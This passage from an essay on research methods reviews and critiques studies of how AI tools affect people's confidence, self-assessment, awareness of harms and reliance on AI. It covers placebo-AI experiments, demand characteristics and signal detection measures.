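People without AI overestimated themselves about as much. With AI, scores were 3.6 points higher and people's estimates of their scores were 3.5 points higher, so they judged the tool's benefit almost perfectly but still overestimated their total scores. The published figures imply that the overestimate with AI could be from about 0.9 points smaller to 0.7 points larger than without it. Koch says the gap between performance and self-assessment widens with AI, but this comparison doesn't support that.

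The comparison has two weaknesses. Fernandes and colleagues recruited 250 people for each group but excluded 43 from the group without AI and only 5 from the AI group, mostly for finishing too quickly, and people who rush may judge themselves differently. The AI users also had less room to overestimate, because they scored higher on a test with a maximum score of 20. There was still no clear difference between the groups in a statistical model that allowed for this ceiling.

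Confidence ratings for individual answers, by contrast, suggest that people without AI were more overconfident than AI users. The published averages imply that AI users rated their confidence at about 85 out of 100 and got 67% right, a gap of about 18 points, while people without AI rated theirs at about 75 and got 49% right, a gap of about 27 points. The slider ran from "unsure" to "certain", so a rating of 75 doesn't strictly mean a 75% chance of being right, but the result shows that a conclusion about overconfidence can depend heavily on which question people are asked.

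People showed little sign of taking credit for the AI's work. Before the first experiment, they thought they would get 11.64 questions right without AI. Afterwards, they thought they would have got 11.61. The second estimate was probably still too high, but using the AI hadn't raised it. Being asked to estimate their scores both with and without AI may have helped people distinguish their own ability from the AI's help. A year of using a chatbot may also have a different effect from an hour.

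They may instead have overrated the AI. On average they guessed that it would have got 17.74 right on its own, when it averaged 13.65. The 17.74 is unreliable, because the guesses vary more than is possible on a scale from 0 to 20, so some people must have entered numbers above 20. But the spread is plausible in two of the four score bands, and the average guesses there were 17.7 and 18.0. Someone who copies answers from a source they think is right 18 times out of 20 will expect to score about 18.

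People had only a weak sense of which answers were wrong, with or without AI (AUC of about 0.62). In the first experiment, 36 people had an AUC of 0.5 or lower, but this doesn't show that they lacked the ability. With 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones, chance alone makes a person's AUC vary by roughly 0.13, which is more than the whole spread of 0.11 between people.

People who rated their own technical knowledge of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more (correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two experiments). Fernandes and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may encourage overconfidence. But nobody tested that knowledge, and people who tend to rate themselves highly will overrate both their knowledge and their scores. That would produce the same correlation even if knowing about AI made no difference.

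In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring band overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overrate themselves most. Some of this pattern is regression to the mean, because people's estimates reflect their usual performance more than their luck on the day. After allowing for chance, Fernandes and colleagues found the effect in people without AI but not in people with it, probably because the AI had made everyone's scores similar and left little difference in skill to misjudge. The top three bands scored exactly 14, 15 and 16.

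People do not always overestimate their performance. On Maier and colleagues' fraction test, people in every group underestimated their scores, by 0.5 to 0.9 questions out of six, with no detectable difference between groups. In a small statistics course described in *Beyond Access* (2026), students with unrestricted AI tended to be underconfident, while those without AI tended to be overconfident. People generally overestimate themselves on hard tasks and underestimate themselves on easy ones, so a tool that makes a task easier can reduce overconfidence without improving people's ability to judge their own performance.

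### Feeling more able

Three studies from 2026 more closely resemble what happens when a school or employer introduces an AI tool and asks people how they got on.

Zahra, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fluency Without Evidence*, followed students in two graduate research-methods courses for a semester. The students used a chatbot instructed to ask questions rather than give answers, and were supposed to state their own position before consulting it. Among the 18 who completed an AI literacy questionnaire twice, the average total rose from 204.0 to 228.7. The researchers report an effect size of 0.94, calculated by dividing the gain by the spread of individual changes. Dividing by the standard deviation of the first scores instead gives 0.60.

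Zahra and colleagues also report that students' knowledge did not change, and warn that the higher ratings may reflect confidence more than ability. The warning is reasonable, but the knowledge test can't show that confidence rose without learning. Its three questions covered concepts in data analysis, not AI literacy. The 11 students who took it both times got 27 of 33 answers right at the start and 31 at the end. That gain of 4 is too small to distinguish from chance, but the most they could have gained was 6.

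The students' ratings of their critical thinking and awareness of their own thinking showed no clear change either, so they didn't just rate themselves higher on everything. The clearest rise was in their rating of how well they understood AI, which a semester of using a chatbot could well have improved. But without a comparison group, we can't attribute the rise to this chatbot. To check whether the ratings were accurate, the researchers would have needed to test the students' AI literacy.

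Wang, Karwankar and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis*, asked 18 people to try AI4OSN, a platform that collects social-media posts, suggests whether each is relevant to a topic and summarises them. Before and after a session of about 45 minutes, people rated their confidence in three research skills from 1 to 5:

| Skill | Before | After | p-value after correcting for nine tests |
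|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 2.72 | 4.06 | 0.001 |
| Labelling data | 2.50 | 3.67 | 0.035 |
| Analysing data | 2.89 | 3.83 | 0.073 |

The correction for multiple comparisons is needed because the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. Nobody tested the skills, and Wang and colleagues say the ratings aren't evidence of lasting learning or verified improvement. The higher ratings could also be quite accurate if people were rating what they could do with the platform, since it collects posts for anyone who types in a few keywords.

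The labelling ratings suggest that people with different experience judged themselves by different standards. The average rating rose from 2.00 to 4.11 among the nine people who had never done social-media research, and from 3.00 to 3.22 among the nine who had. After one session, the novices rated themselves almost a point higher than the experienced researchers. This is probably because the experienced researchers knew from their own projects how hard it is to decide what counts as relevant, not because the novices had overtaken them. The groups are small, but a manager who assigned the labelling by these ratings might have chosen the wrong people.

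*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested four chatbots on 85 participants, most of them university students. One was a standard chatbot, one asked people to explain the answer back, one challenged them with counterarguments, and one gave hints. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one chatbot for two tasks, learning an academic concept and solving a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, people rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, and a researcher marked their answers.

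On the concept task, people with the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 but averaged 1.90 marks out of 3, the lowest of the four groups. People who had to explain the answer back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but averaged 2.36. On the puzzle, the standard group again did worst, scoring 1.40 out of 4, and the group given hints did much better (d = 1.14).

The differences in marks were statistically significant on the puzzle but not on the concept task (p = 0.16), where confidence and marks contrast most sharply. It is also unclear whether the difference in self-ratings is more than chance, because the questionnaire results listed under "understanding" are nearly identical to the results for the marks. There was no pre-test, so the lowest marks don't necessarily mean the least learning.

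Eleftheriou and colleagues describe the people who explained the answer back as the best calibrated and as underconfident. Both descriptions depend on how one compares a rating out of 5 with a mark out of 3. If a rating of 1 means 0% and 5 means 100%, these people rated themselves at 83% and scored 79%, which makes them slightly overconfident. The standard group rated itself at 91% and scored 63%. But someone who rates their understanding as 4 isn't predicting that they will get 75% of the marks. Asking people to predict their mark would have avoided the problem.

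The study gives a reason to distrust satisfaction surveys when choosing an educational tool. A chatbot that makes people explain themselves also shows them what they don't understand, so they may rate themselves lower.

### When confidence matters in its own right

People want confidence from a tool, among other things. A student who stops dreading mathematics is better off even if her marks stay the same, and only she can report how she feels. Confidence also affects what people attempt. Someone who could learn to program but is sure he can't won't try, and no test of his present ability would show what he misses as a result.

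Whether more confidence is good depends on how much a failed attempt costs. Suppose a trainee has a 50% chance of completing a task alone, and success is worth 10 points. If failure costs 2 points, as it might on a practice problem, the attempt is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = +4

Trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above one in six. A trainee who thinks her chance is only 10% will miss a useful opportunity, and a tool that makes her more confident will help her even if it teaches her nothing. If failure costs 20 points, as it might with a client's accounts, the attempt is worth

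0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5

Now she should try only if her chance is above two in three. A tool that leads her to believe it is 80% will do harm. In the first case more confidence helps, but in the second she needs an accurate idea of her chances.

Confidence also affects how people use AI. Koch describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in their own abilities reported putting more effort into checking and steering the AI's output, while those with more trust in the AI reported less critical thinking. In a separate study of 249 people, those who overestimated their own competence tended to ignore AI advice they should have taken. A tool that lowers confidence could lead some people to check AI output less and others to accept good advice more often.

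If confidence matters because it affects behavior, researchers can also record that behavior. The novices in Wang and colleagues' study became much more confident about labelling social-media posts. If the platform is meant to bring newcomers into research, the useful follow-up is to count how many start their own project within six months, compared with similar people who never used it.

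## Measuring awareness

An accountant who works with an AI assistant may get better at spotting wrong figures in a report without realising that the assistant now writes most of her emails. Another may say in a survey that she has become more alert, even though she notices no more than she used to. Researchers therefore have to measure separately whether people notice problems in the work and whether they notice their own reliance on AI, and they can't substitute self-reports for either measurement.

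*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension in a field study of 45 frequent chatbot users. The extension uses a second AI model to check each chatbot reply for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. In the first week it recorded these problems without showing them, and in the second it put a visible flag under each suspect reply. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 users agreed that the flags had made them more aware of potential harms, but their behavior mostly didn't match what they said.

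Their chats changed much less. In the first week, people asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of the replies that the extension had secretly flagged. In the second week, they did so after 10.8% of the visibly flagged replies, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). People may have checked claims outside the chat, which the extension didn't record, but their own ratings of how often they verified important information elsewhere fell, if anything, from 3.71 to 3.27 out of 5. Two to three weeks after the study, 26 of them said they verified replies more than they had before it.

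While the flags are on, people don't have to notice problems themselves. One participant said about later chats, "Without it, I sometimes don't think to check." Recording a third week with the flags hidden again would have shown whether people had learned to notice problems on their own.

### Listing harms before and after an AI aid

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, provide an early example of testing what people can spot instead of asking how aware they feel. They recruited 42 Google employees who had experience writing prompts, the instructions that tell a language model what to do. Each person did three tasks in the same order:

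- They spent up to ten minutes, without help, listing possible harms of an AI feature that shortens emails. For each harm they named who might suffer it and how.
- They spent up to 25 minutes on a system that detects toxic text, with one of three aids to help them think of harms.
- They spent up to ten minutes, again without help, listing possible harms of a feature that summarises articles.

One aid, Farsight, shows news reports about AI failures and a tree of AI-generated suggestions that branches from a product's possible uses to the people affected and the harms they might suffer. The second, Farsight Lite, leaves out the tree. The third is a written guide that combines existing checklists and includes questions to consider and 20 categories of harm.

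| Aid | People | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | 14 | +3.00 |
| Written guide | 14 | −0.14 |

Wang and colleagues were right to take the aid away before the final test, use a new product for it, and compare the AI aids with the kind of guide that practitioners already use. They also had the harms rated by people who didn't know which aid each participant had used. Later studies of similar aids have relied more on people's own impressions. In *RiskLens* (2026), 21 people drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used the aid, and revised the diagram if they felt their approach had changed. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes workshops that measured, before and after, how confident people were in assessing risks.

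The published analysis tests whether each group's change differed from zero, which doesn't establish that the AI aids beat the guide. A direct comparison would probably have favoured the aids. The average change in the number of harms people listed was 2.6 higher with Farsight than with the guide, and 3.1 higher with Farsight Lite. If individual changes in every group had a standard deviation of 2.4, roughly what the published results imply for the two AI aids, the true difference would plausibly lie between 0.7 and 4.4 harms for Farsight and between 1.3 and 5.0 for Farsight Lite. These ranges are wide because each group had only 14 people. They may still be too narrow, because three people listed unusually few harms after using the guide, which suggests that changes in that group varied more.

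The groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers assigned people at random but took their availability into account. Everyone who began with the guide attended a 90-minute session, while half of those who began with an AI aid attended a 60-minute one.

Everyone considered the email feature first and the article feature last. If harms from summarising articles are easier to think of, changing features raised all three groups' final counts. That can't explain why only two groups improved, but it makes 2.42 and 3.00 unreliable as estimates of how much people learned. Reversing the order of the features for half the participants, as with parallel forms of a test, would have solved this.

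Every group used an aid, so the study can't show how much the AI aids helped compared with no aid. Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide was mentally tiring. If it was, the comparison makes the AI aids look better than they are. People also made their final list right after using the aid, so the effect could have faded by the time they designed their next product.

Even if the gain is real, it's unclear what the number of harms measures. Farsight demonstrates a procedure of thinking of a use for the product, listing the people it affects and writing down a harm for each. The test counts harms by who suffers them and how, so someone who follows the procedure can turn one worry into several entries. In a sample of Farsight's output, moderators, social-media users and advertisers each "may feel frustrated or anxious about the accuracy of the AI tool". Several participants said they had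 adopted the procedure, and it may well be worth knowing. But a longer list doesn't show that they would notice a serious flaw they used to miss.

Three people rated each harm from 1 to 4 for likelihood and severity, and the average ratings didn't change detectably in any group. Wang and colleagues conclude that people listed more harms of the same quality, but the raters agreed so little that quality could have fallen undetected. Agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage journalists' reputations, and the raters gave this a 1, a 4 and a 3 for likelihood. If we treat kappa as the reliability of one rater, averaging three raters raises reliability only to about 0.33 for likelihood and 0.23 for severity.

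The test also measured how many harms people could list when asked for as many as possible, which is different from noticing harms without being asked. Wang and colleagues had earlier interviewed ten other Google employees, and none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms when writing prompts. To measure whether people notice harms without being asked, researchers could have them write a prompt for a risky product and count how many raise a concern before anyone mentions harms.

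### Sharper judgement or a lower threshold

People may report more problems because they have become better at telling problems from harmless things, or because they now report doubts they used to keep to themselves. Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how people pick out signals from noise, separates these explanations. It uses the hit rate H, the share of real problems a person reports, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless things they report as problems.

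sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Higher sensitivity means better judgement. A lower threshold means a person needs less evidence before reporting something.

Suppose a reviewer reads descriptions of products with 20 real problems and 50 harmless features before using an AI aid, then does the same with new descriptions afterward.

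| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems reported (of 20) | 10, so H = 0.50 | 14, so H = 0.70 |
| Harmless features reported (of 50) | 5, so F = 0.10 | 11, so F = 0.22 |
| Length of her list | 15 | 25 |
| Sensitivity | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| Threshold | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Her list is two-thirds longer and contains four more real problems, but her sensitivity is still about 1.3. She has become more willing to report things, but no better at telling problems from harmless features. If she had found 14 problems with the original 5 false alarms, her sensitivity would have risen to 1.81. The Farsight study counted harms but had no equivalent of the 50 harmless features, so its results could reflect either better sensitivity or more willingness to report.

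A lower threshold can still be an improvement. The reviewer catches four more problems but also raises six more false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing a problem does more than one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. But her employer might have achieved the same result by telling her to report anything doubtful.

Training can improve sensitivity without much change in the threshold. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) asked 32 US intelligence analysts to judge whether images were real or AI-generated, before and after a 30-minute lesson on telltale signs. Half the analysts saw one set of images first, and half saw the other set first. Sensitivity rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while the threshold fell by 0.12, which could be due to chance. The study had no untrained group, so practice may account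 for some of the gain.

The same paper reports that accuracy on real images rose by 14 percentage points. That figure comes from a term in the statistical model that measures how much the two sets of images differed in difficulty, not how much people changed after the lesson. Averaging the two groups' changes cancels the difference between the sets and gives a rise of about 3 points on real images and 8 on AI-generated ones. Kamali and colleagues describe earlier training by Chen and others that raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5.

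A software course in Finland produced a pattern closer to the reviewer's. In *Integrating AI into Requirements Quality Learning in Software Engineering Education*, Ekanayake Mudiyanselage, Dharmaraj and colleagues (2026) had 72 students judge the same four software requirements on six criteria before and after an assignment with an AI tool. One requirement had several flaws and another had none. Averaged over the criteria, students' agreement with their instructors rose by about 4 percentage points on the flawed requirement and fell by about 6 on the flawless one, which would be expected if students had become more inclined to find fault. This is at most weak evidence, because the study had only one requirement of each kind and no comparison group.

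The students were poor judges of where they had improved. Their agreement with the instructors on whether a requirement left room for negotiation didn't rise for any of the four and fell by 29 points for one. Yet roughly two-thirds or more of the students said the tool had helped them understand that criterion.

### Planted problems and decoys

Researchers could test whether an aid like Farsight improves judgement by giving people product descriptions that contain planted problems and harmless decoys. They would need to decide in advance which is which, and the raters' disagreements show how hard that is when a harm is a matter of opinion. It's easier if a document specifies what counts as a problem. Suppose a company's policy says that its products must delete customers' emails after 30 days and may read attachments. A summariser that keeps emails for a year is then a real problem, while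 one that reads attachments is a decoy, though it may sound alarming.

In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) recommend placing true but surprising statements beside errors, as decoys that look suspicious. In their own test of how well people work with AI, candidates have to catch the errors and leave correct content alone. The researchers have tried the grading mainly on simulated candidates, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works with people.

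Short tests need a small correction because someone who finds all ten planted problems has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number reported and 1 to the total, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.95. Even with this correction, a person's sensitivity on a test with ten problems and ten decoys would typically vary by about 0.7 by chance, so a test of that length can compare large groups but gives little information about one employee.

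If researchers tell people to look for errors, they measure searching rather than awareness. They can avoid this by hiding problems in ordinary work and giving people another reason to read it, such as deciding which product to launch first. They should record whatever people raise on their own before asking whether anything looked wrong. A pre-test of this kind would put people on their guard, so it's best to randomly assign people to use AI or not, and test everyone only afterwards. In a workplace study, someone also has to remove unreported planted errors before they can do damage.

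People have to take the test with the AI off, as in any unaided test. When Peh and colleagues gave a current model a draft containing errors, along with the source material, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. Hints in the wording also undermine the test, even when people work alone, because a sentence that draws attention to a problem helps them notice it.

### Noticing one's own use of AI

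People can be good at finding errors and still misjudge how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues asked one group of people whether they would rather do various simple tasks alone or with an AI model. Another group did the tasks and could use a chatbot. The first group chose AI for 33% of tasks, while the second used it for 47%. The gap was larger for easy versions (20% and 38%) than for harder ones (46% and 57%). For five tasks, including adding 27 and 56, an average of 2.3% of people said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% of those doing the tasks did.

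Yu and colleagues' result is weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that people don't realise how much they use AI. They asked one group about its preferences and measured use in another, because people who had stated a preference might have felt bound to stick to it. The study therefore can't identify anyone who misjudged their own behaviour. The question was also about what people would prefer, and someone can sincerely prefer to do a sum alone but then use a chatbot because it's on offer. Even people who predict their use wrongly may know afterwards what they did.

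The study also found that using AI can lead people to use it more. People randomly assigned to do two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. A forecast of someone's AI use may therefore become out of date soon after they start using AI.

Comparing people's answers with their chat logs is a more direct test. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people how they used chatbots for personal questions, then analysed 140,834 messages from their chat histories. The participants underestimated how often they asked a chatbot to tell them what to think or do. Many were surprised when they saw the analysis.

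Part of this gap may come from errors in the analysis. An AI model sorted the messages into categories, and on a test sample of 219 messages it agreed with each of two human annotators just under three-quarters of the time. The researchers never stored the participants' conversations, so they couldn't check how accurately the model had labelled them. The participants had also agreed to hand over years of private conversations, and people who refuse may be more or less aware of their own habits than people who agree.

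A chatbot's logs leave out people's use of other AI services, and they show what people asked for but usually not what they did with the answer. Someone who requests a paragraph and rewrites it relies on AI less than someone who pastes it unread, although their logs may look the same. A questionnaire can cover every service and what people did with the answers, but its accuracy depends on people's memory and on what they count as using AI. Many wouldn't count the AI summary at the top of a page of search results.

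A better way to measure whether people notice their reliance is to ask them about a specific piece of recent work and check their answer. Suppose a writing tool records that an editor accepted 45 of 60 suggestions last week, or 75%, but she thinks she accepted 40%, an underestimate of 35 percentage points. Her employer sends her weekly reports of her acceptance rate for two months, then stops and asks her again. She now estimates 70%, and the log shows 72%. She has become much more aware of her reliance on AI but relies on it almost as much as before.

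## Expectations and the wish to please the researcher

People who tried the browser extension that flags suspect chatbot replies knew what it was for. Almost all of them agreed that it had made them more aware of harms, which was presumably the answer its makers hoped for. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that reveal to participants what result the researchers want. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) gives the classic account of how these cues work.

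Martin Orne, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, wanted to find a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. Each person got about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each sheet requiring 224 additions, and was told only that the experimenter would return eventually. After five and a half hours people were still working, and the experimenter gave up. In another version, a card told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next. People still kept going for hours, and said afterwards that they had taken the task for something like an endurance test. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, but they show how much effort people will make when a researcher asks.

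Orne thought that most participants want to be a "good subject", someone who helps the study succeed. They work out its purpose from rumours, the recruitment advert, the laboratory and the procedure. If researchers give a test twice with a treatment in between, he wrote, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected". Participants get the same cue in every study that tests them before and after they use an AI tool.

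Suppose Hana joins a study of "how an AI coach sharpens critical thinking". She takes a pre-test, uses the coach for a month and takes a post-test without it. She guesses that her score is supposed to rise, so she checks her answers twice, which she hadn't done on the pre-test, and scores 66 instead of 60. She also rates her critical thinking a point higher, though it hasn't improved.

Ivan, in the same study, doesn't care what the researchers want, but he believes that the coach has made him sharper. He attempts hard questions he would once have skipped, and he also gains 6 points. This is an expectancy effect, or placebo effect. Hana's extra effort will end with the study, while Ivan's may last as long as his belief does, so his employer could benefit from it. But any tool with the same reputation might have produced the same gain, so it would be wrong to attribute it to what the coach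 taught.

Orne thought people respond to demand characteristics mostly without realising it, so the two are often hard to tell apart. He also suspected that when the hoped-for result is too obvious, people try so hard to be honest that they may understate a real improvement.

### Experiments with fake AI

Researchers can isolate the effect of belief by giving people an AI that does nothing. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to unscramble words online. They recruited 369 people for the first experiment and analysed 255, excluding most of the others because they had misunderstood the instructions. They told one group that an AI would adjust the difficulty of the puzzles to their mistakes. They told another that an AI would use a webcam to read stress from their faces and heart rate, and adjust the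 difficulty to that. They told the third that they would get no AI. In fact, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

Only the story about mistakes clearly raised people's expectations, and neither story detectably changed how many puzzles they solved. The second experiment recruited 100 people and analysed 75, who each solved 40 puzzles with the fake webcam AI and 40 without it, in random order. They expected to solve about three more puzzles with the AI and afterwards still believed it had helped, but they solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it.

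In both experiments, people who expected more also tended to solve more. The correlation was 0.25 in the first. In the second, how much more a person expected from the AI half correlated at 0.28 with how much better they did in it. Kosch and colleagues treat this as partial support for a placebo effect on performance, but it has other explanations. People who are good at word puzzles have reason to expect a good score. In the second experiment, people who felt they were getting better at the puzzles would expect more from whichever half came next, and would probably do better in it.

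Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023; conference version 2024), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to lower people's expectations of an AI system. They tested 66 people in a laboratory and kept the data from 64. Each person saw a letter flash up for a twentieth of a second and pressed a key to identify which of two letters it was. They did this 200 times with an "active" AI, which supposedly used electrodes on their fingers to adjust the pace to their stress, and 200 times with the AI "inactive". Half had read that the system was cutting-edge and improved performance. The other half had read that it was unreliable and had made earlier users slower and more stressed.

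People expected to do better with the AI whichever description they had read. They did do slightly better, answering in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and getting 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. Practice made a bigger difference, since the average time fell from 619 milliseconds in the first half to 596 in the second.

Kloft and colleagues argue that demand characteristics can't explain the improvement, because people who had been told to expect worse results also did better. But someone who has come to a laboratory to test an AI, and has electrodes on their fingers, may assume that the researchers want it to work, whatever the written description says. Sincere belief in the AI doesn't explain the result well, because only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the system, and the improvement didn't depend on whether they had.

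Chance is a more likely explanation than the paper suggests. Its statistical model allowed people to differ in their overall speed but not in how much the fake AI sped them up, which makes the average effect look more certain than it is. The paper gives an effect size of 0.12 for speed, relative to how much the change in speed varied from person to person. With the 58 people in that analysis, a simple comparison of each person's two averages would put the true effect between about 8 milliseconds slower and 22 milliseconds faster.

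In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (May 2026) reported a similar test with a computer mouse. Some companies sell mice as "AI-assisted" when the AI is only a button that opens a chatbot. The researchers had 28 students click on targets of various sizes and distances with the same ordinary mouse under three descriptions: no AI, an AI that predicted and smoothed the cursor's path, and an AI that used signals from a sensor under the other hand. They staged a small connection error to make the software seem real.

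| Experiment | People in the performance analysis | Expectation with fake AI and without | Performance with fake AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | 75 | 24.4 and 21.1 puzzles of 40 | 61.2% and 60.8% solved |
| Kloft and colleagues | 58 | 142 and 130 right of 200 (estimates before and after the task combined) | 90.1% and 89.4% right |
| von Felten and colleagues, predictive AI | 28 | 5.6 and 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7 | 5.57 and 5.54 bits a second |
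| von Felten and colleagues, sensor AI | 28 | 5.6 and 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7 | 5.60 and 5.54 bits a second |

The last measure combines speed and accuracy. The students' ratings of effort and ease of use also showed no clear difference between the three descriptions. But a company that relied on the interviews would have concluded that its AI worked, because students called the predictive mouse "smoother" and "faster", and one was pleased that it needed smaller hand movements.

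All three papers found that telling people a story about AI raises their expectations, and in two of them people still credited the fake AI after using it, so users' praise for an AI tool is weak evidence that it helped. Scores on tasks with right answers seem much harder to shift, but the experiments can't rule out a modest effect. In the second word-puzzle experiment, the true effect could be anything from lowering the share of puzzles solved by about 5 percentage points to raising it by 6, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations either way. Many of the gains and losses reported in trials of real AI tools are no larger than that.

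These experiments also measured performance while people thought they had the AI's help, so the results apply to output scores. They don't show how people who believe an AI has trained them perform when tested alone.

### Lessons from brain training

Research on brain training comes closer to that situation. People practise on memory games or video games for hours or weeks, then take tests without the games so that researchers can see whether the practice has improved their minds in general. In careful studies, researchers gave the comparison group another activity that took just as long, assuming this would control for the placebo effect.

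Boot, Simons and colleagues (2013), in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology*, argued that giving the control group a different activity isn't enough to rule out placebo effects. People who spend ten hours on memory exercises will expect to do better on a memory test, while people who spend that time on crosswords may not. Unless both groups expect the same improvement on the same test, a difference in their results could come from their different expectations.

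Some studies had found that people's attention and perception improved after they played action games. University of Illinois' *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies* describes two surveys of 200 people each. People watched a clip of either an action game or one of the slower games that comparison groups usually play, such as *Tetris*. They then saw the tests used in the original studies and said whether playing the game would improve their scores. They expected more improvement from the action game on exactly the tests where the studies had found more improvement.

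Because of this match, the original studies can't show whether the training or people's expectations caused the improvements. People may have guessed correctly that a fast shooting game trains quick visual attention. The same problem arises in a trial that gives one class an AI writing tutor and another a grammar worksheet for the same number of hours, because only the tutor sounds like it will greatly improve students' essays.

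The recruitment advert alone may be enough to create such a difference. Jarrett (2016), in *Are the benefits of brain training no more than a placebo effect?*, describes an experiment by Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues with 50 people. Some had answered an advert saying that brain training can improve the mind, and others had answered a neutral advert for a study. All took intelligence tests, spent one hour on a memory exercise and took more tests the next day. Those who had answered the suggestive advert improved and the others did not, although both groups had done equally well on the exercise. An hour is too short for the training to have raised intelligence.

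However, people chose which advert to answer. Those who answered the suggestive one believed more strongly that intelligence can grow, but the advert may have attracted people who already believed this rather than persuading them. Such people might also have tried harder on a second test whatever the advert had said.

In *Expectation effects in working memory training*, Parong, Seitz and colleagues (2022) told some people that their training would improve their thinking and others that it would make their thinking worse, and used deception to make them feel that this was happening. Some people in each group trained on a memory task over several sessions and others on trivia questions. On the tests immediately after training, people with positive expectations did better than people with negative ones, whether they had practised memory or trivia.

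The evidence for this is borderline. Parong and colleagues report p = 0.044 from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.09. After they told participants the truth, the difference on a later test was no longer statistically significant, but the benefit of the memory training still was. The study also had no group that received no message, so we can't tell whether the positive message raised scores or the negative one lowered them.

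Goncalves et al. (2026) list eight studies, including these two, that found signs of expectancy effects in cognitive training, and cite others that found none. A researcher testing an AI tool should therefore treat expectations as a possible source of a small false gain, but not assume they explain every gain.

### When people react to not having the AI

Most of these biases make the tool look better than it is, but the comparison group's reactions to the trial can bias the result in either direction. Staff who lose a draw for AI licences may work harder to prove that they don't need one, which methodologists call compensatory rivalry. Or they may feel passed over and stop trying, known as resentful demoralisation. Suppose an AI tutor adds 4 points to people's unaided scores. If rivalry raises the comparison group's scores by 3 points, the measured effect will be only 1 point, while if demoralisation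 lowers them by 3, it will be 7.

A public draw is fair, but everyone learns who lost. Promising the losers the tool in three months reduces the resentment, though some may then put off learning until it arrives, which would again make the tool look better than it is. Researchers can record how long people practise and how many questions they skip, to check whether the comparison group is behaving unusually. They can also randomise whole offices and tell each one only about its own arrangements. This requires many offices and works best if they have little contact with each other.

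Participants may also expect AI to harm them. Someone who has read that chatbots weaken the mind, and then has to work without one, may take the first hard question as proof and give up. In an experiment on how AI affects skill, giving up would look like lost ability.

*Beyond expectations* (2026) suggests that negative expectations can lower scores even when positive ones don't raise them. Older adults did an attention task online before and after hearing a sound that had no real effect. Those told it would impair their attention did worse, while those told it would help felt a benefit but performed no better than people given neutral instructions.

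It is unclear how far this applies to AI, because researchers have struggled to make people pessimistic about it. In a follow-up by Kloft and colleagues, 90 people read the discouraging description and explained what they expected. Only 4 expressed distrust of the AI when asked about their overall performance, and 9 when asked about their speed. Even people who had to show they understood the description expected to do slightly better with the AI. But these questions were about working with an AI. Many people might expect a chatbot to help them today and still expect to be worse off without it next year, and the second belief is the one that could distort a test of unaided ability.

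### Why people know they have used a chatbot

Drug trials control for expectations by giving the comparison group an identical pill without the drug. A chatbot has no equivalent, because people read its answers and would notice within minutes if they were useless. Parong and colleagues point out that whatever makes a training programme work will also make it look and feel different from a programme that lacks it.

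In the fake-AI experiments, researchers avoided this by claiming to adjust something people couldn't easily check, such as the difficulty of the next puzzle. Real tools sometimes make adjustments like this too. Students in the later trial that Bastani describes would have struggled to tell whether software was choosing their next problem. Researchers can also hide who is helping, as in the LearnLM trial that compared an AI with human tutors. They can therefore compare two versions of an AI, or an AI with a person, without people knowing which they have. But they can't do the same when comparing a chatbot with no chatbot, because people would know whether they had used one.

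### Remedies and their limits

The easiest precaution is neutral recruitment. An advert can invite people to a study of how they solve problems, without mentioning AI or improvement, and researchers can randomly assign groups only after everyone has signed up. This prevents people who expect to improve from gathering in one group, as they could in Foroughi's experiment. But participants can still form expectations once a chat window opens, and they often have a right to know beforehand that a study involves AI.

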